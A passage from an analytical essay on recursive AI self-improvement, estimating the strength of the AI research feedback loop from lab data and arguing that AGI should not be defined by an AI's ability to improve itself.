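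Higher efficiency raises capability because the same chips can train a better model, and higher capability raises the rate of improvement because a better model helps researchers more. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more efficiency produces 2% more capability, and that each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%. Then 1% more efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Because elasticities multiply around a loop, a low elasticity at any link weakens the whole loop.

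Past discoveries also affect the next one directly, regardless of AI. They can make it easier by providing tools and ideas, or harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made. If this direct effect is 0.5, the total elasticity in the example is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

One is the dividing line because the growth rate equals new improvements divided by the efficiency already achieved. If the flow of improvements rises by 1.1% when efficiency rises by 1%, growth speeds up even without more researchers or chips. At exactly one, growth continues at a steady percentage. Below one, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found a direct effect well below one, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms also fall below one unless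 AI's own contribution makes up the difference.

If efficiency is initially tripling every year and the total elasticity stays at 1.1, the equation reaches infinity after about nine years. But elasticities change as research advances. If the total were above one this year and below one three years later, progress would accelerate for a time without exploding.

For measurement, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

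return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Research effort combines people, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments. The return to research includes the direct effect, and during steady progress it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the three factors. In the illustration, the direct effect falls 0.5 short of the dividing line and AI contributes 0.6, so the loop strength is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. The loop strength exceeds one exactly when the total elasticity does.

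### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Human judgement is the bottleneck that AI companies discuss most. A research project might take 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and running experiments and 40 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days, a speedup of 2.2. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes 40 days, a speedup of 2.5. Beyond that point, better coding no longer speeds up new improvements.

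Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Favaro and Clark nevertheless expect people's share of the work to be small enough for large gains. They think "eureka" moments are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They argue that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, their evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can steer far more work. That conclusion is too strong. If setting direction takes 5% of the work, automating everything else can make the whole process at most 20 times faster. That would transform a company, but the acceleration would fade as the process approached that limit.

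Experiments require computing power as well as judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A tenfold increase in AI researchers would not make a week-long experiment finish sooner. No one knows how far better planning can replace additional experiments. Economists have tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

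A related problem is that many algorithmic advances seem to help large training runs much more than small ones, so an automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could keep finding better algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them. A reasonable reply is that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they kept getting more chips, and an AI confined to a fixed supply could look for methods that suit that supply.

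Data may also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Filtering the text used in early training is probably a one-time gain, but AI may be able to help create the exercises used in later training. Others find that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have. If so, a shortage matters less.

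Even a real acceleration may be temporary, since AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The run then needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so its overall efficiency almost doubles. Making that process a million times as efficient instead would add almost nothing. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed.

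METR saw something like this in a July 2026 experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues recount. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteer developers compete to train quickly. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. One task can't represent all AI research, and agents have improved since July, but a loop that depended on agents like these would have weakened quickly.

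Money can relieve some bottlenecks. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This economic loop already operates within single companies. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower, so their result covers only what AI can do with the resources it has.

### The calibration

To put numbers on the three factors, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year. They assume research effort did too, since staff numbers and chip supply both grew at about that rate. The return to research is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

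Comparing models' index scores with the computing power used to train them gives a response of capability to efficiency of about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). With these numbers, the loop strength exceeds one only if each additional point on the index raises the natural logarithm of research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, which is an increase of about 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 17%.

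Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56.

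With a return to research of 1, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. At a loop strength of 0.56, a doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to multiply research effort by about 1.5, so people and chips have to supply the rest. To sustain itself over those 16 points, the loop would have needed an uplift of about twelvefold (e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7).

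All three numbers are uncertain, and the return to research is more uncertain than it looks. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Other estimates are 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Only the first row of the table below is Cunningham and colleagues' result. Each of the other rows uses their formula with one number changed.

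| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Published calibration | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Uplift is twofold instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The tenfold estimate would reverse the result. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If so, the return to research would be lower, which would reduce the loop strength again. AI companies publish too little about their spending to determine whether the result reverses.

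Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 figure the best-measured of the three. It relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more computing power would. If algorithmic advances work mainly at large scale, that assumption is false, and comparing the models shows only the effect of computing power.

The fourfold uplift is the weakest number in the calculation. It is the median estimate from 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using the model Claude Mythos Preview with their output without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and a METR survey of technical workers found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. The uplift also applies only to people's own work, which is just part of research effort. One older estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and the table's last row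 accounts for this. The calculation also combines the uplift reported for Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

These problems with the uplift mostly suggest that 0.56 is too high. The main reason to think it too low is that it averages over the whole period since February 2025, whereas the current loop depends on the latest models. The staff's estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the index rose by 7 points in that time, the staff's estimates imply a loop strength of about 1.1, or about 0.7 if it rose by 11 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger, and the evidence better supports the second claim.

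A better measurement would give different AI models to randomly chosen researchers and compare their progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes such a pilot. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to speed up a script that adapts an existing model to new data. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Under the calibration, this speedup would reach the threshold only if the two models were less than about four index points apart and the gain applied to all of research, not just one easily scored task.

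### What the laboratories measured

AI companies published more about their own automation in 2026 than ever before, but most of their figures measure how much work AI does. Self-sustaining acceleration depends instead on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. These numbers establish a feedback loop but can't establish more, because a company can produce eight times the code and still discover improvements at the same rate.

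The company also tested how well Claude does research with a fixed goal, which bears on how far research can be automated. It asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

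In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow progress they otherwise can't see. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from AL0 to AL5. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.

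Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. This is the company's most direct evidence about its own strict definition, which Claude was still far from meeting. The six-month rise is remarkable even if the exact percentages are unreliable, as they may be when Claude models both collect and judge the evidence. The index does not measure cost, although automatability depends on it, and a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of research progress.

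OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An AI classifier judged how often the agents succeeded at their assigned tasks, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

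OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a sequel with the same main title published on November 18, reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

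OpenAI's success rates show that AI is still well short of automating research. To replace researchers, an AI would have to complete nearly all such tasks and the longer ones, and also choose which tasks to do. The rates are a poor measure of how much AI accelerates research, because researchers pick which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. A flat success rate could therefore conceal progress, and a rising one could understate it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an outside assessment of public models for METR, found that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

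### Choosing experiments

Research taste is the bottleneck that AI companies most often describe as human. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions, and measures the last two separately from coding. The AI being tested only describes experiments and interprets results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. There are eight tasks, such as selecting text for training a small language model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

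Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If a model reaches a given score in half the expert's computing time, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

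This is strong evidence that AI can match or beat experts, at far lower cost, at one part of research that many people thought would remain human, and it supports the claim that this part can be automated. But the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks can also be scored clearly and quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

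They also had a model classify 540 of the AIs' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the humans' work, like that of the better AI runs, combined known methods. The result shows that nobody needed originality to do well here, not that AI lacks an originality the experts displayed. A loop that has to run for years may need it.

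TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problems, where other evidence is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in a research session. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

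Unlike most laboratory figures, TasteVal's can be used directly in the condition for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues counted only the research work that AI does and left taste for later. But AI with better taste can also speed up research by choosing experiments that yield more progress from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151 per point, just below the threshold of 0.154.

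The threshold applies to all research effort, however, and experiments are only part of it. The rest has to come from the first channel, in which AI researchers do more work as they become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI runs the entire laboratory, the two channels together sustain acceleration for most plausible values of that gain. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as in tasks that fit on one chip. The result also depends on spending nothing on human researchers. If they still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only for the more favourable half of those values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

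## The argument for defining AGI by self-improvement

The original argument about self-improving machines began with general ability. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes this passage in *The Singularity* (2010) and builds his own version of the argument on it. Many people now describe the opposite order, in which AI becomes superhuman at coding and mathematics, takes over AI research, and then acquires its other abilities. Some of them conclude that AGI arrives when AI takes over the research.

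Good needed no evidence to infer that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at designing machines, since that is one of the activities. The reverse argument is harder, because a machine that surpasses people at designing machines might be useless at everything else. Anyone who starts from skill at machine design needs evidence that the other abilities will come with it.

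### Good's order and its reversal

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already used the same order. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than the baby. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) likewise expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

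The reversed order, in which self-improvement comes before intelligence, is almost as old. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1966 that rapid evolution would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". He expected people to begin to see what they call intuition and intelligence only as such a machine improved itself.

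Chalmers states the reversed order most carefully, using two abilities he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, because a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating other systems with G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both G and H will explode unless something prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of H.

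On this account, programming could start the process without general intelligence. Chalmers allows that even a system far below human level overall could start it, though he finds it unclear whether any such system will exist. But this theory describes what would happen and doesn't define "intelligence" as G. Chalmers also points out that most abilities people care about don't amplify themselves, so each one's link with G needs separate evidence. He finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

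### The San Francisco consensus

The view that self-improvement comes before AGI is best known as the "San Francisco Consensus", a name given by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In a talk in Washington in April 2025, he predicted that within a year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers" and AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics. According to the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he then said that computers were already writing 10 to 20% of the code in research programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called this recursive self-improvement. He predicted that AGI would follow in three to five years, and superintelligence within six. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports that he used the name jokingly, because most of the people who believed this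 lived in San Francisco.

In the same talk, Schmidt defined AGI as a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician", which is a very demanding test of breadth. He presents self-improvement as how AI will reach that level, not as part of the definition.

Schmidt has also changed what he means by self-improvement. By his usage in April 2025, it had already begun. In December 2025 he told an audience at Harvard that "recursive self improvement is when it's learning on its own" and that this was "not true today", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In March 2026 he again said that it was not happening yet, in an interview published by The Singju Post (2026). If AGI were defined as the start of self-improvement, then by his April 2025 usage it would have arrived when AI was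 writing at most a fifth of the code.

Accounts of the consensus also differ on what it contains. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) describes self-improvement as its critical threshold. But Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an essay in which Schmidt names three central premises, none of which is self-improvement. They are that ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, that superintelligence may be two to five years away, and that the benefits will be unprecedented.

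Laboratory leaders mostly treat the loop as a cause as well. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected AI to match Nobel laureates across many fields within a few years. His reason was that developers would make models that were "good at coding and good at AI research" and use them to produce the next generation faster, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. In this account, coding is a means to broad ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought AI was already beginning to pass human-level AGI on the way to superintelligence, which is a claim about AI's level and doesn't depend on a loop.

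Schmidt's and Amodei's statements are forecasts rather than definitions, but some less famous people do define AGI this way. In online discussions of AI timelines, some people define it as the point at which human researchers have finished their part, and AI needs only time and a working data centre to become capable of anything. RAND's review collected eight definitions, including the automation of nearly all AI research.

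### The argument in five premises

The case for the definition is easier to assess in steps:

1. AI research consists mainly of coding, mathematics and experiments.
2. AI that is superhuman at these can replace the people who do AI research.
3. Once AI replaces them, AI progress becomes self-sustaining.
4. AI's other abilities soon follow.
5. The name "AGI" should mark the point after which most of the important changes follow.

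Therefore, AGI arrives when AI becomes superhuman at coding and mathematics and begins to improve itself.

The first four premises are predictions about research and technology, and the fifth is a proposal about how to use the term "AGI." Even if the four predictions came true, someone who rejected the fifth premise could still say that AGI arrives later, when the other abilities do.

The third premise is a version of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that it could fail if, for example, a 10% increase led to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving, they would never add up to more than about 21%. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence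 explosion lack support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the self-improvement loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself. The fourth premise is a separate empirical question for each ability.

### What AI researchers do

The first premise roughly describes how AI researchers spend their days. They write code, run experiments, read the results and repeat. But "mainly" is too weak to support the second premise, which is about replacing people. A judge may spend most of the week reading documents, but a machine that only reads well could not replace a judge. To replace AI researchers, AI must also do the parts of their job that aren't coding or mathematics.

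Experiments also differ from coding and mathematics because they require chips and time as well as skill. Amodei conceded at Davos that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, added that hardware may limit the speed of self-improvement once it involves robots and other physical systems.

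Yampolskiy's account of self-improvement helps distinguish improvements an AI makes itself from those that come from its surroundings. Almost any system gets better with more memory or faster processors, but buying them doesn't make it better at improving itself. To count as self-improving, the system would have to invent a faster type of memory, not just acquire more of the existing type. By this standard, training a larger model on more chips improves a company's AI but isn't self-improvement, even if the AI ordered the chips.

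### Whether coding skill brings judgement

Schmidt supports the second premise with an argument about the number of researchers. A company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent, and it might soon have a million agents, since they need only electricity. He says AI research has clear metrics, so the agents can measure their progress. The San Francisco view is that this would be "essentially a superintelligence moment", and that it is two to three years away.

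On this view, a million agents don't need good judgement because they can try everything and keep what works. But chips limit how many experiments the agents can run, so having more agents makes judgement more important. Suppose each of the thousand researchers could run ten experiments a week. If the company has no more chips than before, the million agents have to share the same 10,000 experiments, or one for every hundred agents. They would actually have fewer, because the agents themselves run on chips. If each agent has one idea a week, the company can test at most 1% of the ideas, and it has to choose which.

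Metrics help less than Schmidt suggests. He tells a story about a young programmer who writes a specification and an evaluation function, starts the AI at seven in the evening, and finds the work finished in the morning. Schmidt says the same work would have taken him and ten programmers at Google six months. The AI did nearly all the labour, but the programmer decided what to build and how to judge success. Schmidt expects the very best programmers to become more valuable because people still have to control these systems.

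Improvement is especially hard to recognise in a general-purpose AI. Yampolskiy observes that an improvement in one area may come with a decline in another, which makes it difficult to say that a new version is better overall. A laboratory can measure whether a program runs faster, but if a model gets better at mathematics and worse at giving medical advice, whether it has improved depends on what people want from it. An AI that improves itself by a metric covering only coding and mathematics will probably become extremely good at those, but not necessarily at anything else.

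Hassabis thinks AI also lacks another kind of judgement. He said at Davos that coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because their results are verifiable. AI could solve existing problems, he said, but could not yet come up with the question or the hypothesis, which he called "the highest level of scientific creativity". He expected AI to manage this eventually, but thought one or two ingredients might be missing.

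AI research may need less of this creativity than physics does. Many of its questions are obvious, such as how to train the same model with fewer chips, and Anthropic's researchers think that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks. AI has also become better at choosing experiments. In the TasteVal tests, the best model did this more efficiently than human experts, though only on problems that people had selected and could score clearly. So judgement doesn't look permanently beyond AI. But these tests measure judgement separately from coding, which would make little sense if skill at one guaranteed skill at the other.

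The second premise is therefore false as it stands, or at best unproven. It becomes plausible if "superhuman at coding, mathematics and experiments" includes choosing the experiments and deciding what counts as an improvement. But this changes the definition's threshold from superhuman coding to the ability to do everything AI researchers do, which is harder to reach and observe.

Hassabis gives another reason to doubt that self-improvement will come before general intelligence. He said that closing the loop completely "may need AGI itself" in some domains, where problems are messier and answers are slow to check. Yampolskiy reports a similar objection from critics who describe a catch-22, in which self-improvement needs superhuman ability to get started. If they are right, general intelligence comes first, as Good supposed, and a working loop would be evidence that AGI had already arrived.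 However, Hassabis can "definitely see" the loop working in coding and mathematics. Which order is correct depends largely on whether AI research is more like mathematics or the messier domains.

### Naming AGI after its consequences

There is a serious argument for the fifth premise. A government that wants to influence how AI develops has to act while people still do the research. Once AI can do the rest of the research, no further human discovery is needed, and any ability AI lacks today may be only a matter of time. A test of breadth might give its result too late for the government to act. There may also be no clear moment when a system with uneven abilities matches people at everything, while handing over the research to AI could be a more definite event.

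An AI that only does AI research isn't general, but that alone is a weak objection to defining AGI by self-improvement. A term doesn't have to be literally accurate if everyone understands its new meaning. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, and physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms.

This definition could mislead people because they still use "general" AI to mean the opposite of narrow AI, whereas they no longer take "atom" to mean something that can't be split. A minister who hears that AGI has arrived will reasonably infer that it can do much of the work of a civil servant. If the announcement means only that a company's AI can now do the company's research, the minister will probably have misunderstood an important piece of news.

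A threshold can be important without sharing a name with what comes after it. During take-off, a plane reaches a decision speed, beyond which the pilots no longer have room to stop safely and must continue. Most of what matters about the flight follows from passing that speed, but the plane is still on the runway, so the crew needs separate words for passing it and for being airborne. "Automated AI research" is already a good name for the corresponding threshold in AI.

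The premise is also too permissive, because any early enough cause has most of its effects ahead of it. Schmidt estimated in March 2026 that the world was "10 or 15%" of the way into AI's impacts, which would leave at least 85% still to come. If AGI is the point after which most of the changes follow, it had arrived by then, although Schmidt said in the same interview that self-improvement had not begun. The invention of the methods behind today's language models would also qualify as AGI.

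Supporters could answer that they mean the point after which the changes no longer depend on human research. This is much more precise, but it isn't obviously the point that matters most. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects even as its capabilities grow quickly. And if "AGI" meant whatever produces the biggest changes, the claim that AGI will change the world would be true by definition, although people who make it usually mean it as a prediction.

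Sarma and colleagues show how to get most of the practical benefit of defining AGI by self-improvement without adopting that definition. They define AGI mainly by whether AI can do most kinds of valuable work as well as people do, and they don't require self-improvement. They treat AI speeding up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. If AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, they advise planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. A government can act on that trigger without deciding whether the AI is general.

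### Self-improvers that are not general intelligences

If self-improvement defines AGI, everything that improves itself should be an AGI. Natural selection is a possible counterexample. It turned single-celled organisms into people without an outside designer, and some of its products, arguably including sexual reproduction, made later adaptation faster. This makes it a candidate for recursive self-improvement, and it is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. But it can't answer a question or make a plan, and nobody considers it a general intelligence.

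Chalmers acknowledges that evolution might count as an indirect example of a self-improving system, and excludes it by requiring a more direct way of creating the next system. That exclusion needs some care because AI models don't write their successors' weights directly either. They write and run training programs, which adjust the weights through many small changes.

A more modest example is a script that automatically fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The script could look for tasks that the model does badly, collect examples, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and send similar requests to that copy in future. It would improve the whole system every night without human help. But the script would not understand any of the tasks, and an engineer could write it in an afternoon.

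Yampolskiy would classify the script as ordinary rather than recursive self-improvement, because a recursive system must get better at improving itself. He gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, with the gains reaching zero after a few more passes, for a total of about 24%. Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection to tune software, also find the easy improvements first and then slow down.

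Requiring recursion therefore excludes the script, but a definition based on what a system could eventually become also needs a time limit. Suppose a system takes a week to make its first improvement, and each later improvement takes five times as long as the one before. Ten improvements would take about 47,000 years. The system might become capable of anything given unlimited time, but no government or company would need to prepare for it.

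Even fast, recursive improvement would not be enough. An AI could keep getting better at designing AI that designs AI, yet remain unable to negotiate a contract or notice that a patient is confused. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode, but the abilities that don't depend on it would not improve. To exclude this system, supporters would have to require that the improvement spread to most other abilities. This would add a breadth criterion to the definition, and that criterion would decide the hard cases.

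### General intelligence without self-improvement

Conversely, something can be generally intelligent without being able to improve AI, as most people are. Very few people could make a useful contribution to AI research, so a definition of general intelligence that requires this ability would exclude nearly everyone and abandon the usual standard of comparison, which is human intelligence.

Supporters could reply that humanity as a whole can do AI research. Chalmers calls the human case the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence. But people normally compare an AI with a person or a profession, not with the entire species over several generations. Supporters could also reply that many people could learn to do AI research with enough time and teaching. That may well be true, but it makes the ability to learn the mark of general intelligence, and AI research just one of countless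 things that a general intelligence could learn.

A model with fixed weights is another test case, because in the most literal sense it never improves itself. If such a model could do all office jobs as well as the people who hold them, it would very probably be an AGI by the definition that Sarma and colleagues use.

AI research is an office job, so a fixed-weight model that could do every office job could also build a better successor. Yampolskiy raises the same puzzle about the word "self". If each version replaces most of the previous version's code, the system is creating a different system that serves the same goals. AI companies' plans fit this description, since they want each model to help build the next one. The fixed-weight example therefore shows that an AGI need not modify itself, but it doesn't show that an AGI could be unable to do AI research.

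A model could be able to work as an accountant, a lawyer, an architect, a teacher and everything else that people do at a desk, but be only a mediocre AI researcher. By the self-improvement definition it wouldn't be an AGI, however much of the world's work it did, but very few people who had spent a week with it would agree.

The ability to improve AI is a reasonable requirement for superintelligence, though only one of many. Good's machine had to surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. ASI is usually defined as far exceeding the best humans in almost all intellectual work, and it would be very strange if AI research were an exception. AGI is held to a much lower standard, so the ability to improve AI is a poor requirement for it.

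### One model in two companies

The definition has another problem if it requires AI progress to accelerate, because acceleration depends on a company's computing power, data and staff as well as its model. Suppose a model's gains apply to all of its developer's research, which would give the developer a loop strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. A second company licenses the same model, but the gains apply to only a third of its research effort because people and experiments account for the rest, so its loop strength is 0.4. The model would be an AGI at the first company but not at the second.

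The loop strength in the first company could also fall below one over time, if the easiest discoveries run out or experiments take up a larger share of the budget. By this definition, the company would then no longer have AGI, even if its model had become much better. A third company without the data to train a successor would have no loop at all, whichever model it used.

Some supporters might accept all this and say that AGI is a property of a whole company, including its chips and researchers. That would be consistent, and people do call countries industrialised without asking which machine is responsible. But AGI would then mean a rate of progress rather than an intelligence, and the definition would belong with those based on AI's effects.

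A better reply is to define AGI by the ability to do AI research, whether or not progress accelerates. Chalmers similarly distinguishes between having a capacity and exercising it. He argues that disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention can stop a system from creating a better one even if it has the ability. Under this definition, either both companies' models count as AGI or neither does, because they would do equally well in the same laboratory.

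Evaluators could turn this into a test. They would give the model and a team of expert researchers the same chips, data, budget and deadline, ask each to build a better AI, and compare the results on tasks that neither had seen. The test could give a result before any company had handed its research over to AI, which is an advantage over waiting for progress to accelerate. But it would be expensive, and a company might have good reasons not to let outsiders run it.

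This reply makes the definition depend on conditions that somebody has to choose. A model might be able to build a better successor with 100,000 chips but not with 1,000. Chalmers admits that it can be unclear whether a system short of resources lacks an ability or just can't use it. The choice of a standard budget will therefore partly determine when AGI arrives.

Supporters wanted to define AGI by its consequences, so the more damaging concession is that the repaired definition no longer requires acceleration. A model could pass the test and change very little if its owner lacked chips, a law forbade its use, or new ideas had become too hard to find.

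The remaining criterion is the ability to do one profession's work. That profession is difficult and unusually important, but a system that can do its work is general only if the work requires broad intelligence or if the other abilities do follow.

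## Whether the loop leads to general ability and superintelligence

An AI that keeps getting better at AI research may or may not get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are used for the rest of the economy's useful work, from treating patients to running a shop. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capabilities help find the next improvement.

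### When only the algorithms speed up

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the same as before, except that only narrow capabilities count. New improvements must rise by more than 1% for each 1% increase in efficiency. Broad capabilities could therefore stagnate while the loop ran faster every year.

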